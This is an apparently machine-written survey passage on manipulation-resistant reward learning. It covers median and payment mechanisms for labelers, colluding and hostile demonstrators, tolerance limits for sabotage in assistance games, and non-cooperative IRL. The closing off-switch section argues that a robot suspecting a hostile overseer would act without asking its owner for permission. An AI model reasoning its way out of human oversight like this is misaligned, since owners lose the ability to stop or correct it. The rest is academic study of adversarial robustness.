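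Taking medians does not by itself stop labelers from gaining by misreporting. Suppose three labelers give detail weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, and warmth weights of 0.4, 1 and −1. The medians are 0.2 for detail and 0.4 for warmth, so the balanced answer from the earlier example beats the detailed one by 0.30 to 0.15. Labeler 1 slightly prefers the detailed answer, which scores 0.75 under their own weights, while the balanced one scores 0.70. If they falsely report a warmth weight of 0, the median warmth weight falls to 0 and the detailed answer wins by 0.15 to 0.10.

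Labeler 1 gains from this lie because the model can't offer more detail without giving up warmth. The paper's guarantees therefore assume that the average features of the possible policies fill a box, so the model can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes each feature to the top or bottom of its range, depending only on whether that feature's median weight is positive or negative. Labelers can't gain by lying in this case, because a false report can flip the median's sign away from the one they want but never toward it. In real answers, features seldom vary this independently, since more detail usually means more length.

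Even with this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the learner has to estimate the weights from votes. A labeler who slightly likes a feature might seem to dislike it by chance, and can guard against this by voting more consistently than they feel. The gain from any lie is at most of the order of

κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of votes per labeler and δ is the probability that the bound fails. κ is large if the pairs that the labeler judged reveal little about some policy the method might choose. Guarantees for honest data usually depend only on how well the data cover the best policy, but a liar could steer the learner towards any policy. Four times as many votes per labeler halve the possible gain.

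If everyone is honest, the policy's welfare falls short of the best by at most the order of

√(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C measures how well the data cover the best policy. The same bound holds if labelers exaggerate in whatever way suits them best, because exaggerating a weight without changing its sign does no harm here. The first term shrinks as more labelers take part, but the second grows unless each of them also casts many more votes. With 100 labelers, ten features, C = 1, and constants and logarithms ignored, the first term is 0.32, and the second is that small only if each labeler casts a million votes.

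The first term also depends on the median weight being close to the average weight when there are many labelers. The proof assumes that labelers' weights are independent draws from one distribution without extreme values, but this doesn't guarantee that the two are close if the distribution is lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers give jokes a weight of −1 and 40% give them a weight of 4. The average is 1, so jokes would raise welfare, but the median is −1, so the method would remove them however many labelers vote.

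### Charging labelers for their effect on others

With payments, the learner can keep maximising total reward. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as a city's hospitals. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members, and training maximises the members' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove that without payments a group can usually gain by lying, for instance by reporting zero reward for its least favourite answer.

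Their remedy extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a classic payment rule from economics. Each group pays

(the others' total if the group had not taken part) − (the others' total now that it has),

where both totals include the drift penalty. In the example of detail and warmth, labeler 2 would get 0.5 from the balanced answer if labeler 1 stayed away. If labeler 1 votes honestly, the learner still picks the balanced answer, so labeler 1 pays nothing and keeps a reward of 0.5. If labeler 1 lies, labeler 2 gets nothing and labeler 1 has to pay 0.5. That leaves labeler 1 with 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, less than honesty would have earned.

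Sun and colleagues show that, for common drift penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best choice differs from this one only by amounts that don't depend on the group's own report. A developer who employs labelers could therefore pay each one a fixed wage minus the charge. If the reported reward models have errors of at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its rewards.

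Computing the charges takes an extra training run per group, to see what the model would have been like without that group. The paper suggests comparing the final model with versions saved during training instead, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Alternatively, the company could stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but might leave the company owing money to a group. In experiments with two simulated groups and Llama-2-7B, lying improved the model for the group that lied, but the charge always outweighed the benefit. In these experiments, the model for each report was chosen from a fixed set of blended models rather than newly trained.

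The basic mechanism needs people to state their rewards as numbers, which many can't do. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts it to people who only compare options. Other payment schemes, such as the one Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, are also meant to reward effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to draw out honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. A charge also deters only labelers who care about the money at least as much as about the result.

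### Weights that follow accuracy

A developer can also reward accurate labelers with influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extend a method they first proposed in 2024. In each round, workers report how likely it is that one answer is correct, such as a claim that a road is congested. The platform averages their reports according to their weights and trains the model on the result. Later it learns the truth, for instance from road sensors, and updates each worker's weight:

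new weight = old weight × (1 − α · average squared error),

where α sets how quickly weights change.

Whether a worker does better by reporting honestly depends on the exact formula the platform uses. Suppose a worker believes there is a 60% chance of congestion, and the truth is recorded as 1 for congestion and 0 for none. The platform gives a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An honest report of 0.6 gets an expected weight of 0.3, but a report of 0.8 gets 0.6. If the platform uses squared error instead, the honest report does better, with an expected error of 0.24 compared with 0.28 for the exaggerated one. Hao and Duan prove that two standard alternatives still encourage lying. Updating weights by an exponential formula rewards exaggeration, and expectation-maximisation, described earlier, rewards workers for agreeing with the majority.

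With N workers and T rounds, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T · ln N / 2), so the average excess per round approaches zero as T grows. In a simulation with five workers and 500 rounds, the most accurate worker ended up with over 90% of the total weight.

This method assumes that workers want influence or pay for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that labelers care about the final policy. As with the reliability scores described earlier, a labeler could build up weight with honest reports, then use it to sway the one question they care about. The method also requires the platform to learn the truth eventually, which is possible for traffic jams but not for questions of taste.

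### Labelers who want to do damage

Some of these guarantees hold even if labelers are hostile, while others require them to act in their own interest.

| Method | Holds whatever people report | Requires self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median | A labeler gains little by lying, even if all the others are hostile | The policy's welfare is close to the best |
| Charges | Each group pays for the loss it causes the others, as measured by their reports | Groups report honestly, so training maximises true welfare |
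| Accuracy weights | The platform does nearly as well as the worker with the most accurate reports | Workers report what they believe |

Hao and Duan state the guarantee for accuracy weights assuming honest workers, but the same algebra works for any reports. With 50 workers and 5,000 rounds, the platform's average squared error would be at most 0.06 above that of a single accurate worker, even if the other 49 were hostile. This doesn't contradict the one-half limit, because the verified answers act as trusted data. But the guarantee covers only average error, so it doesn't rule out a few lies about one road.

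A lone saboteur who can't avoid the charges can do only as much damage as they can afford to pay for. This limit applies to damage as measured by the other labelers' reports.

The pessimistic median limits a saboteur differently. A saboteur who wants to lower everyone's welfare in effect has the average labeler's reward with the weights reversed. If the method's assumptions hold, misreporting that reversed reward gains the saboteur almost nothing over reporting it honestly. Tricks with semicolons no longer help, and the saboteur has about as much power as one honest dissenter. A group of saboteurs can still win on any feature where the honest labelers are closely divided.

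### Colluding groups

How far colluding labelers can shift a median depends on how many of them there are, not on how much each one exaggerates. Suppose 81 honest labelers and 20 colluders each report a weight for one feature. If the colluders all report weights below every honest one, the median moves from the 41st lowest honest weight to the 31st, however low the colluders go.

With several features, colluders can also trade votes. Suppose the model can set its use of jokes and of lists anywhere from −1 to 1, and three labelers have these weights:

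| Labeler | Jokes | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 |

If everyone is honest, both medians are negative and the model avoids jokes and lists. Labelers 1 and 2 each get −4, and labeler 3 gets 10. Neither labeler 1 nor labeler 2 can gain by lying alone. But if labeler 1 claims to like lists and labeler 2 claims to like jokes, both medians become positive. Labelers 1 and 2 then each get 4 and labeler 3 gets −10, so the total falls from 2 to −2.

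*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) reports that taking the median of one quantity is strategyproof, even against groups, if each person has an ideal value and likes results less the further they are from it. It also reports that taking the median of each feature separately protects only against individuals. Switching to another rule may not help. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) cites a proof about choosing a point on a plane, such as the site of a public building. A strategyproof rule for this choice must take a separate median along each of two axes if it treats everyone alike and never picks a site when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

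Charges are even easier for colluders to defeat. Suppose a group of ten people wants answer Q, two groups of one person each want answer P, and everyone values their preferred answer at 1. Q should win 10 to 2. If each small group claims to have 20 members, P wins 40 to 10. P would still have won 20 to 10 if either small group had stayed away, so neither appears to have changed the result and neither pays anything. One attacker with two accounts could do the same.

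## How much hostile evidence an assistance game can survive

Medians and charges are meant to remove a labeler's reason to lie. An assistance game assumes the labeler has no such reason, because the human and the machine share a payoff. A machine that relies on this assumption can interpret the human's actions as teaching and learn faster than it would with ordinary IRL, but it is easier to mislead.

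### Why a teacher's actions carry more evidence

In a simulated task from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human steers a robot around a grid, and the robot then acts alone from a random position. An expert who ignores the robot's need to learn goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that spot is. A human who anticipates how the robot learns also visits the second-best area. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and learned a better policy from these instructive routes than from the expert's.

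That robot still used ordinary IRL. It could learn even more if it expected the human to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that is learning whether it may walk on the grass and already knows that the pavement is fine. If both are fine, a "literal" human, who only wants to reach the goal, is equally likely to use either. A "pedagogic" human would always cross the grass, to show that it is fine. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the human take the pavement. The probability that the grass is off limits rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds, if the robot assumes the human is literal, and to 1 if it assumes the human is pedagogic.

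Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calculate how large this difference can be. A human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a tower of two. One target shape needs both remaining blocks beside the tower, while the other needs one beside it and one on top. If the human puts a block beside the tower, ordinary IRL can at most double the odds of the first shape, because a perfectly rational human who wanted the second shape would do the same half the time. If the robot initially gave the first shape a probability below one third, it will build the second one whatever the human does.

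A robot that expects the human to teach it will infer that a human who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, since only that shape needs one there. If both players are perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of the first shape after one block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible because the human can always redirect it, but a saboteur can redirect it too. Bayes' rule can't revise a probability of 1, so a robot that took this certainty literally would never recover from one hostile block or one honest mistake.

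### A tolerance condition for hostile actions

Recent work on assistance games has mostly made them easier to solve while keeping the shared payoff. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee 63% of the best achievable reward and prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, but their model assumes that both players optimise the same reward. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the assistant's incentive to deceive the human, which leaves open what happens when a human wants to deceive the assistant.

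A simple calculation shows how much deception a robot could withstand. It is an illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose an office robot learns from anyone who uses it and is weighing two rewards, one true and one false. Its log-odds are the logarithm of the true reward's probability divided by the false one's. By Bayes' rule, each action changes the log-odds by the logarithm of

P(action | true reward) / P(action | false reward).

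Let h be the average amount that an honest action adds, and m the most that a hostile action can subtract. If a share q of the actions are hostile and the robot treats them all as honest, the average change per action is at least

(1 − q) · h − q · m.

This is positive, so that belief moves towards the truth even in the worst case, only if

q < h / (h + m).

Suppose each action points to one of the two rewards, and honest actions point to the true one 80% of the time. A right action adds ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, to the log odds of the true reward, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. An honest action therefore adds h = 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 on average, while a saboteur who always points to the false reward subtracts m = 1.39 per action. The limit on hostile actions is 0.83 / (0.83 + 1.39), or 37.5% of the total. If honest actions are right only 60% of the time, h is 0.08, m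 is 0.41 and the limit is about 17%. If they are right 75% of the time, the limit is one third, the same as the threshold for hostile votes in the first section.

Below the limit, the robot eventually becomes nearly certain of the true reward, but hostile actions slow it down. If honest actions are right 80% of the time and evidence accumulates at its average rate, the robot needs about six actions to go from even odds to 99% certainty when everyone is honest, and about 28 when 30% of the actions are hostile.

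A robot that helps while it learns can't always wait that long, and the limit doesn't account for harm it does before then. If 20% of actions are hostile, a robot that follows the first action it sees will be wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% if everyone is honest. After nine actions, the figures fall to 19% and 2%.

### Strong signals, caps and models of hostility

Suppose the robot also recognises a special teaching signal, such as a slow, deliberate demonstration. Honest people use it for one action in ten and are right 99% of the time when they do, while a saboteur can use it for every action. Each use of the signal is worth ln(0.99 / 0.01), or 4.60, more than three times as much as an ordinary action.

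| What the robot learns from | h | m | Limit on hostile share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions only | 0.83 | 1.39 | 37.5% |
| Ordinary actions and teaching signals | 1.20 | 4.60 | 21% |
| The same, with evidence capped at 1.39 per action | 0.88 | 1.39 | 39% |

The signal makes the robot learn faster from honest people but nearly halves the hostile share the robot can tolerate. If honest people used the signal for every action, h would be 4.50 and the limit would be 49.5%. The danger comes from the gap between the evidence honest people usually give and the strongest evidence a saboteur can give.

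Capping the evidence from each action closes most of this gap, but makes the robot learn about a quarter more slowly when everyone is honest. Giving every action half as much weight would not help, because it would halve both h and m and leave the limit unchanged.

The robot could instead model hostility, but it would need to know how saboteurs behave as well as how many there are. Suppose it knows that 40% of actions come from saboteurs who always point to the false reward. It then expects only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all actions to be right, so it should treat each action as weak evidence for the opposite reward. It will eventually find the truth, even though 40% is above the limit. But saboteurs who know this can mislead the robot by behaving honestly. About 80% of the actions will then be right, and the robot will conclude that the false reward is true.

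Keeping track of who took each action is safer. Suppose the robot thinks that each person has a 10% chance of being a saboteur who acts as an honest person with the opposite reward would. As in the earlier staple example, no number of actions from one person can move the robot from even odds to more than 90% certainty, a change in log odds of ln 9, or 2.20. After enough actions, each honest person adds nearly 2.20 to the log odds of the true reward, and each saboteur subtracts about as much. The share of saboteurs that the robot can tolerate therefore approaches half, however many actions each saboteur takes, provided that each person has only one account.

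### When the model of people is wrong

A robot can misread people who mean no harm, and expecting them to teach makes this worse. Milli and Dragan compare two mistakes, treating a teacher as literal and treating a literal person as a teacher. They prove that if the human and robot share a payoff, the second mistake never leads to a better result than the first. They first show that when the robot assumes the human is literal, a teaching human does at least as well as a literal one. They then show that when the human is literal, a robot that assumes this does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because its model is correct.

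They also used data from 60 people who moved around grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some people played only for points, while others also earned points if a learner could work out from their route which colours were safe. The robot that expected teaching did badly with the first group, as the theorem suggests. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with the second group, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, which explained only part of its poor performance with real people.

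Lazarski and Fernández Fisac take a more favourable view. They argue that a robot that expects people to teach it responds more to their actions, even if its model is inaccurate, and so gives them more control over what it does. This benefits people who understand the robot, but it also gives a saboteur more control. Milli and Dragan's theorem doesn't show which of the two robots does better in that case, because the theorem relies on the shared payoff.

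*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small error in the human model can distort the inferred reward. Its first theorem shows that if actions are continuous, then for any dataset and any model, there is some human behaviour that is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and makes the observed actions the most likely ones, but still leads to a large error in the inferred reward. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards.

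The proof changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. For certain rewards, the human is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action very close to the observed one, but the interval is so small that the overall distribution hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice because the construction is adversarial. This is less reassuring when the demonstrator is an adversary, because an adversary at least controls which actions enter the dataset.

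Their second theorem gives a better guarantee under an extra condition:

expected squared error ≤ (2 / c) · D.

D is the average KL divergence between the human's true behaviour and the model, over the states the human visits. The condition is that each action's log probability, as a function of the reward parameters, always curves downwards by at least c.

Even a few saboteurs can break this condition. Suppose 10% of actions come from people who always choose the worse of two options. As the difference in reward grows, honest people choose the worse option less and less, but its overall probability never falls below 10%. The logarithm of that probability therefore levels off instead of falling ever more steeply, so the guarantee no longer applies.

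Hong and colleagues tested only honest mistakes. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood how the environment worked or were still learning the task, and built another model from ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The reward error shrank as the model of the human improved, and there was no sign that a small modelling error caused a disaster. But *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference much more than the differences between one kind of irrationality and another did.

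A robot can also test its model by changing the situation. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a robot that decides which doors to unlock in a maze, watches the route a human takes and uses that route to choose the next layout. This gave much better reward estimates than watching the human in one fixed maze. The paper assumes that the human and robot share a reward, however, and a saboteur who consistently headed for a false target would look honest in every layout.

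### Several people with different aims

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) replaces the single human with several people, each with a private reward. They first give demonstrations, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person wants the robot to do what suits them, but nobody wants to harm the others. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies, with demonstrations in place of votes.

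They then looked for a lie that would benefit a demonstrator when the robot pools everyone's demonstrations and runs maximum-entropy IRL. This common method finds a reward under which the robot's expected behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrations, so people can gain by exaggerating, as they can when scores are averaged. Suppose two people each demonstrate for 40 steps, and the first spends 10 of them in the garden. If the second wants the robot to spend 20 steps there, they should spend 2 × 20 − 10 = 30 steps there.

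In the experiment, two people each gave one demonstration in a 5-by-6 grid with three features. The second person's true weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. A program searched for the demonstration that would serve this person best, counting both its immediate reward and its effect on the robot. The best demonstration was honest when the first person cared only about the first feature, but misleading when the first person cared only about the third. The misleading demonstration changed both the reward the robot inferred and the route it took. The search assumes the second person already knows what the first one demonstrated, but it is fast enough that limited computing power would not prevent anyone from lying.

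### Demonstrations that cost something

Lying is less attractive if people have to live with what they demonstrate. Someone who cooks a meal they dislike to mislead a kitchen robot still has to eat it. A later paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), models this by giving each person a total payoff of

β · (own reward from the demonstration) + (own reward from what the robot does).

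Let M be the most that a person can gain from the robot's behaviour, and let g be the smallest difference between their best demonstration and any worse one. A lie costs at least β · g and gains at most M, so it never pays if

β > M / g.

If M is 1 and g is 0.2, people stay honest when they care more than five times as much about the demonstration as about the robot's later behaviour. The paper defines M as the highest reward for a single step. A robot that acts for 40 steps could give someone up to 40 times that much, so the threshold for longer tasks should probably be higher than the paper's. In the paper's grid experiment, the second person became honest only when β was above 100.

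Smaller losses from lying can still prevent many lies. Suppose three people vote among three options, with ties broken at random, and one of them values A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.1. If the other two vote for B and C, an honest vote for A makes a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for B makes B win, which is worth 0.4. If this person also receives the value of whatever they vote for, the honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the lie is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80. With β = 1, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth.

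The first paper reaches a similar result by making the demonstrations longer. Each person controls the robot for T turns and receives the reward from every choice, and the robot then makes one choice for everyone. Suppose a person's favourite option is worth 1 and the next best 0.8. With more than 50 turns, choosing the favourite less than 90% of the time is always worse than choosing it every time, because the person spends more than five turns on other options. Five such turns give up at least 5 × 0.2 = 1 in reward, which is the most the robot's final choice could be worth.

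Even if people honestly demonstrate their favourite options, the robot may still not find the best choice for the group. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot reward each person only once for a given choice, so that they go on to reveal their second and third choices.

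Whether these losses deter a saboteur depends on what the saboteur enjoys. If someone enjoys making a mess during the demonstration as much as having the robot make one later, the theorem applies and they will demonstrate their real preference for mess. The robot then counts that preference once among everyone else's, which limits the damage in a large group.

But a saboteur who cares only about the final result loses nothing by giving a false demonstration, and neither does someone who is indifferent between the meals but wants the kitchen robot to fail. An outside payment can also outweigh what a demonstrator loses by lying. In the example with 50 turns, a demonstrator who lies every time loses 50 × 0.2 = 10, so a rival company could buy 50 false demonstrations with any payment the demonstrator values at more than 10. A developer can't observe β or g for each person, so it can't check that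 the threshold holds for the people it most needs to deter.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's chatbot Tay would not have learned racist language if it had read messages from people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones. People using their own work accounts have a reason to behave because they could lose their jobs, but that risk doesn't apply to an attacker using a stolen account.

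### An opponent who hides the objective

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the shared payoff with a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender, in which only the attacker knows the reward. The defender wants to learn the reward because it shows what needs protecting, but the attacker has a reason to hide it.

In the example, on each of two nights a thief chooses to rob a museum or a gallery, and a guard chooses one building to watch. The thief always succeeds at an unguarded building and succeeds half the time at a guarded one. A theft from the museum is worth 2/3 to this thief and one from the gallery 1/3, but the guard doesn't know which the thief prefers. The table shows the thief's expected gain over both nights.

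| Guard's plan | Thief goes to the museum twice | Thief goes to the gallery, then the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the gallery, because past thieves preferred it | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Toss a coin each night | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Toss a coin, then watch the building the thief chose first | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Toss a coin, then do the same with probability 7/8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Watch the museum, knowing the thief prefers it | 0.67 | 0.67 |

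Zhang and colleagues compare the first and third plans against a thief who goes to the museum twice, and conclude that the guard does better by learning during the game than by relying on old records. The other figures follow from the same rules. A thief who expects the guard to learn can raise the gain from 0.83 to 0.92 by visiting the gallery first. The guard can remove this advantage by responding to the first theft slightly less often, which limits the thief to 0.88 with either strategy. This is the lowest limit the guard can guarantee without knowing which building the thief prefers. Not knowing this increases the guard's loss by about 0.21 compared with the last row.

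To apply Bayes' rule here, a defender would need to know how an attacker with each aim behaves, but the attacker chooses that behaviour to mislead. Zhang and colleagues instead have the defender solve a second game, in which the attacker picks an aim and receives a bonus that depends on it. The defender updates these bonuses after each action and uses them to choose its next move, without estimating how likely each aim is.

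Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated computer networks with 6 to 10 nodes and ten possible aims for the attacker. On average, attackers gained less against a defender that learned their aim during the game than against one that had inferred it from past attacks. The setup favoured the defender that learned during the game, because the attacker's aim usually differed from the one in the past data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can deceive for only so long, because it eventually has to pursue its real aim.

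That is less true of a hostile demonstrator in reward inference. The thief has to enter the museum to gain anything, but a saboteur only has to make two staples and the robot will make the rest. To guarantee a result against such a person, the robot has to ignore the demonstration. In the paperclip example, if the owner wants only one kind of item, making 50 of each guarantees 50 useful items. Following the demonstration yields 90 if the demonstrator is honest and none if they are hostile. The guarantee therefore yields 40 fewer useful items when the demonstrator is honest, and following the demonstration is better on average if the probability of honesty is above 5/9.

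### Whether to obey the off switch

A robot that suspects hostility may also become less willing to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that is unsure whether an action would be good for a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human is rational, letting them decide is never worse than the alternatives, because they will stop the robot only when the action is bad.

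Their formula for the robot's incentive to wait works for any human behaviour, so it can include a saboteur who allows only bad actions. Let G be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit, and L the probability that it is bad times its average harm. If the person at the switch is hostile with probability q, letting them decide is the best choice only if

q < min(G, L) / (G + L).

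Suppose an action has a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. The robot should wait for permission only if the probability of hostility is below 10%. If it estimates that probability at 15%, it will act without asking, even when the person at the switch is its honest owner. If the possible harm is 9 units, the expected good G and the expected harm L are equal, and the robot should wait as long as the probability of hostility is below 50%.
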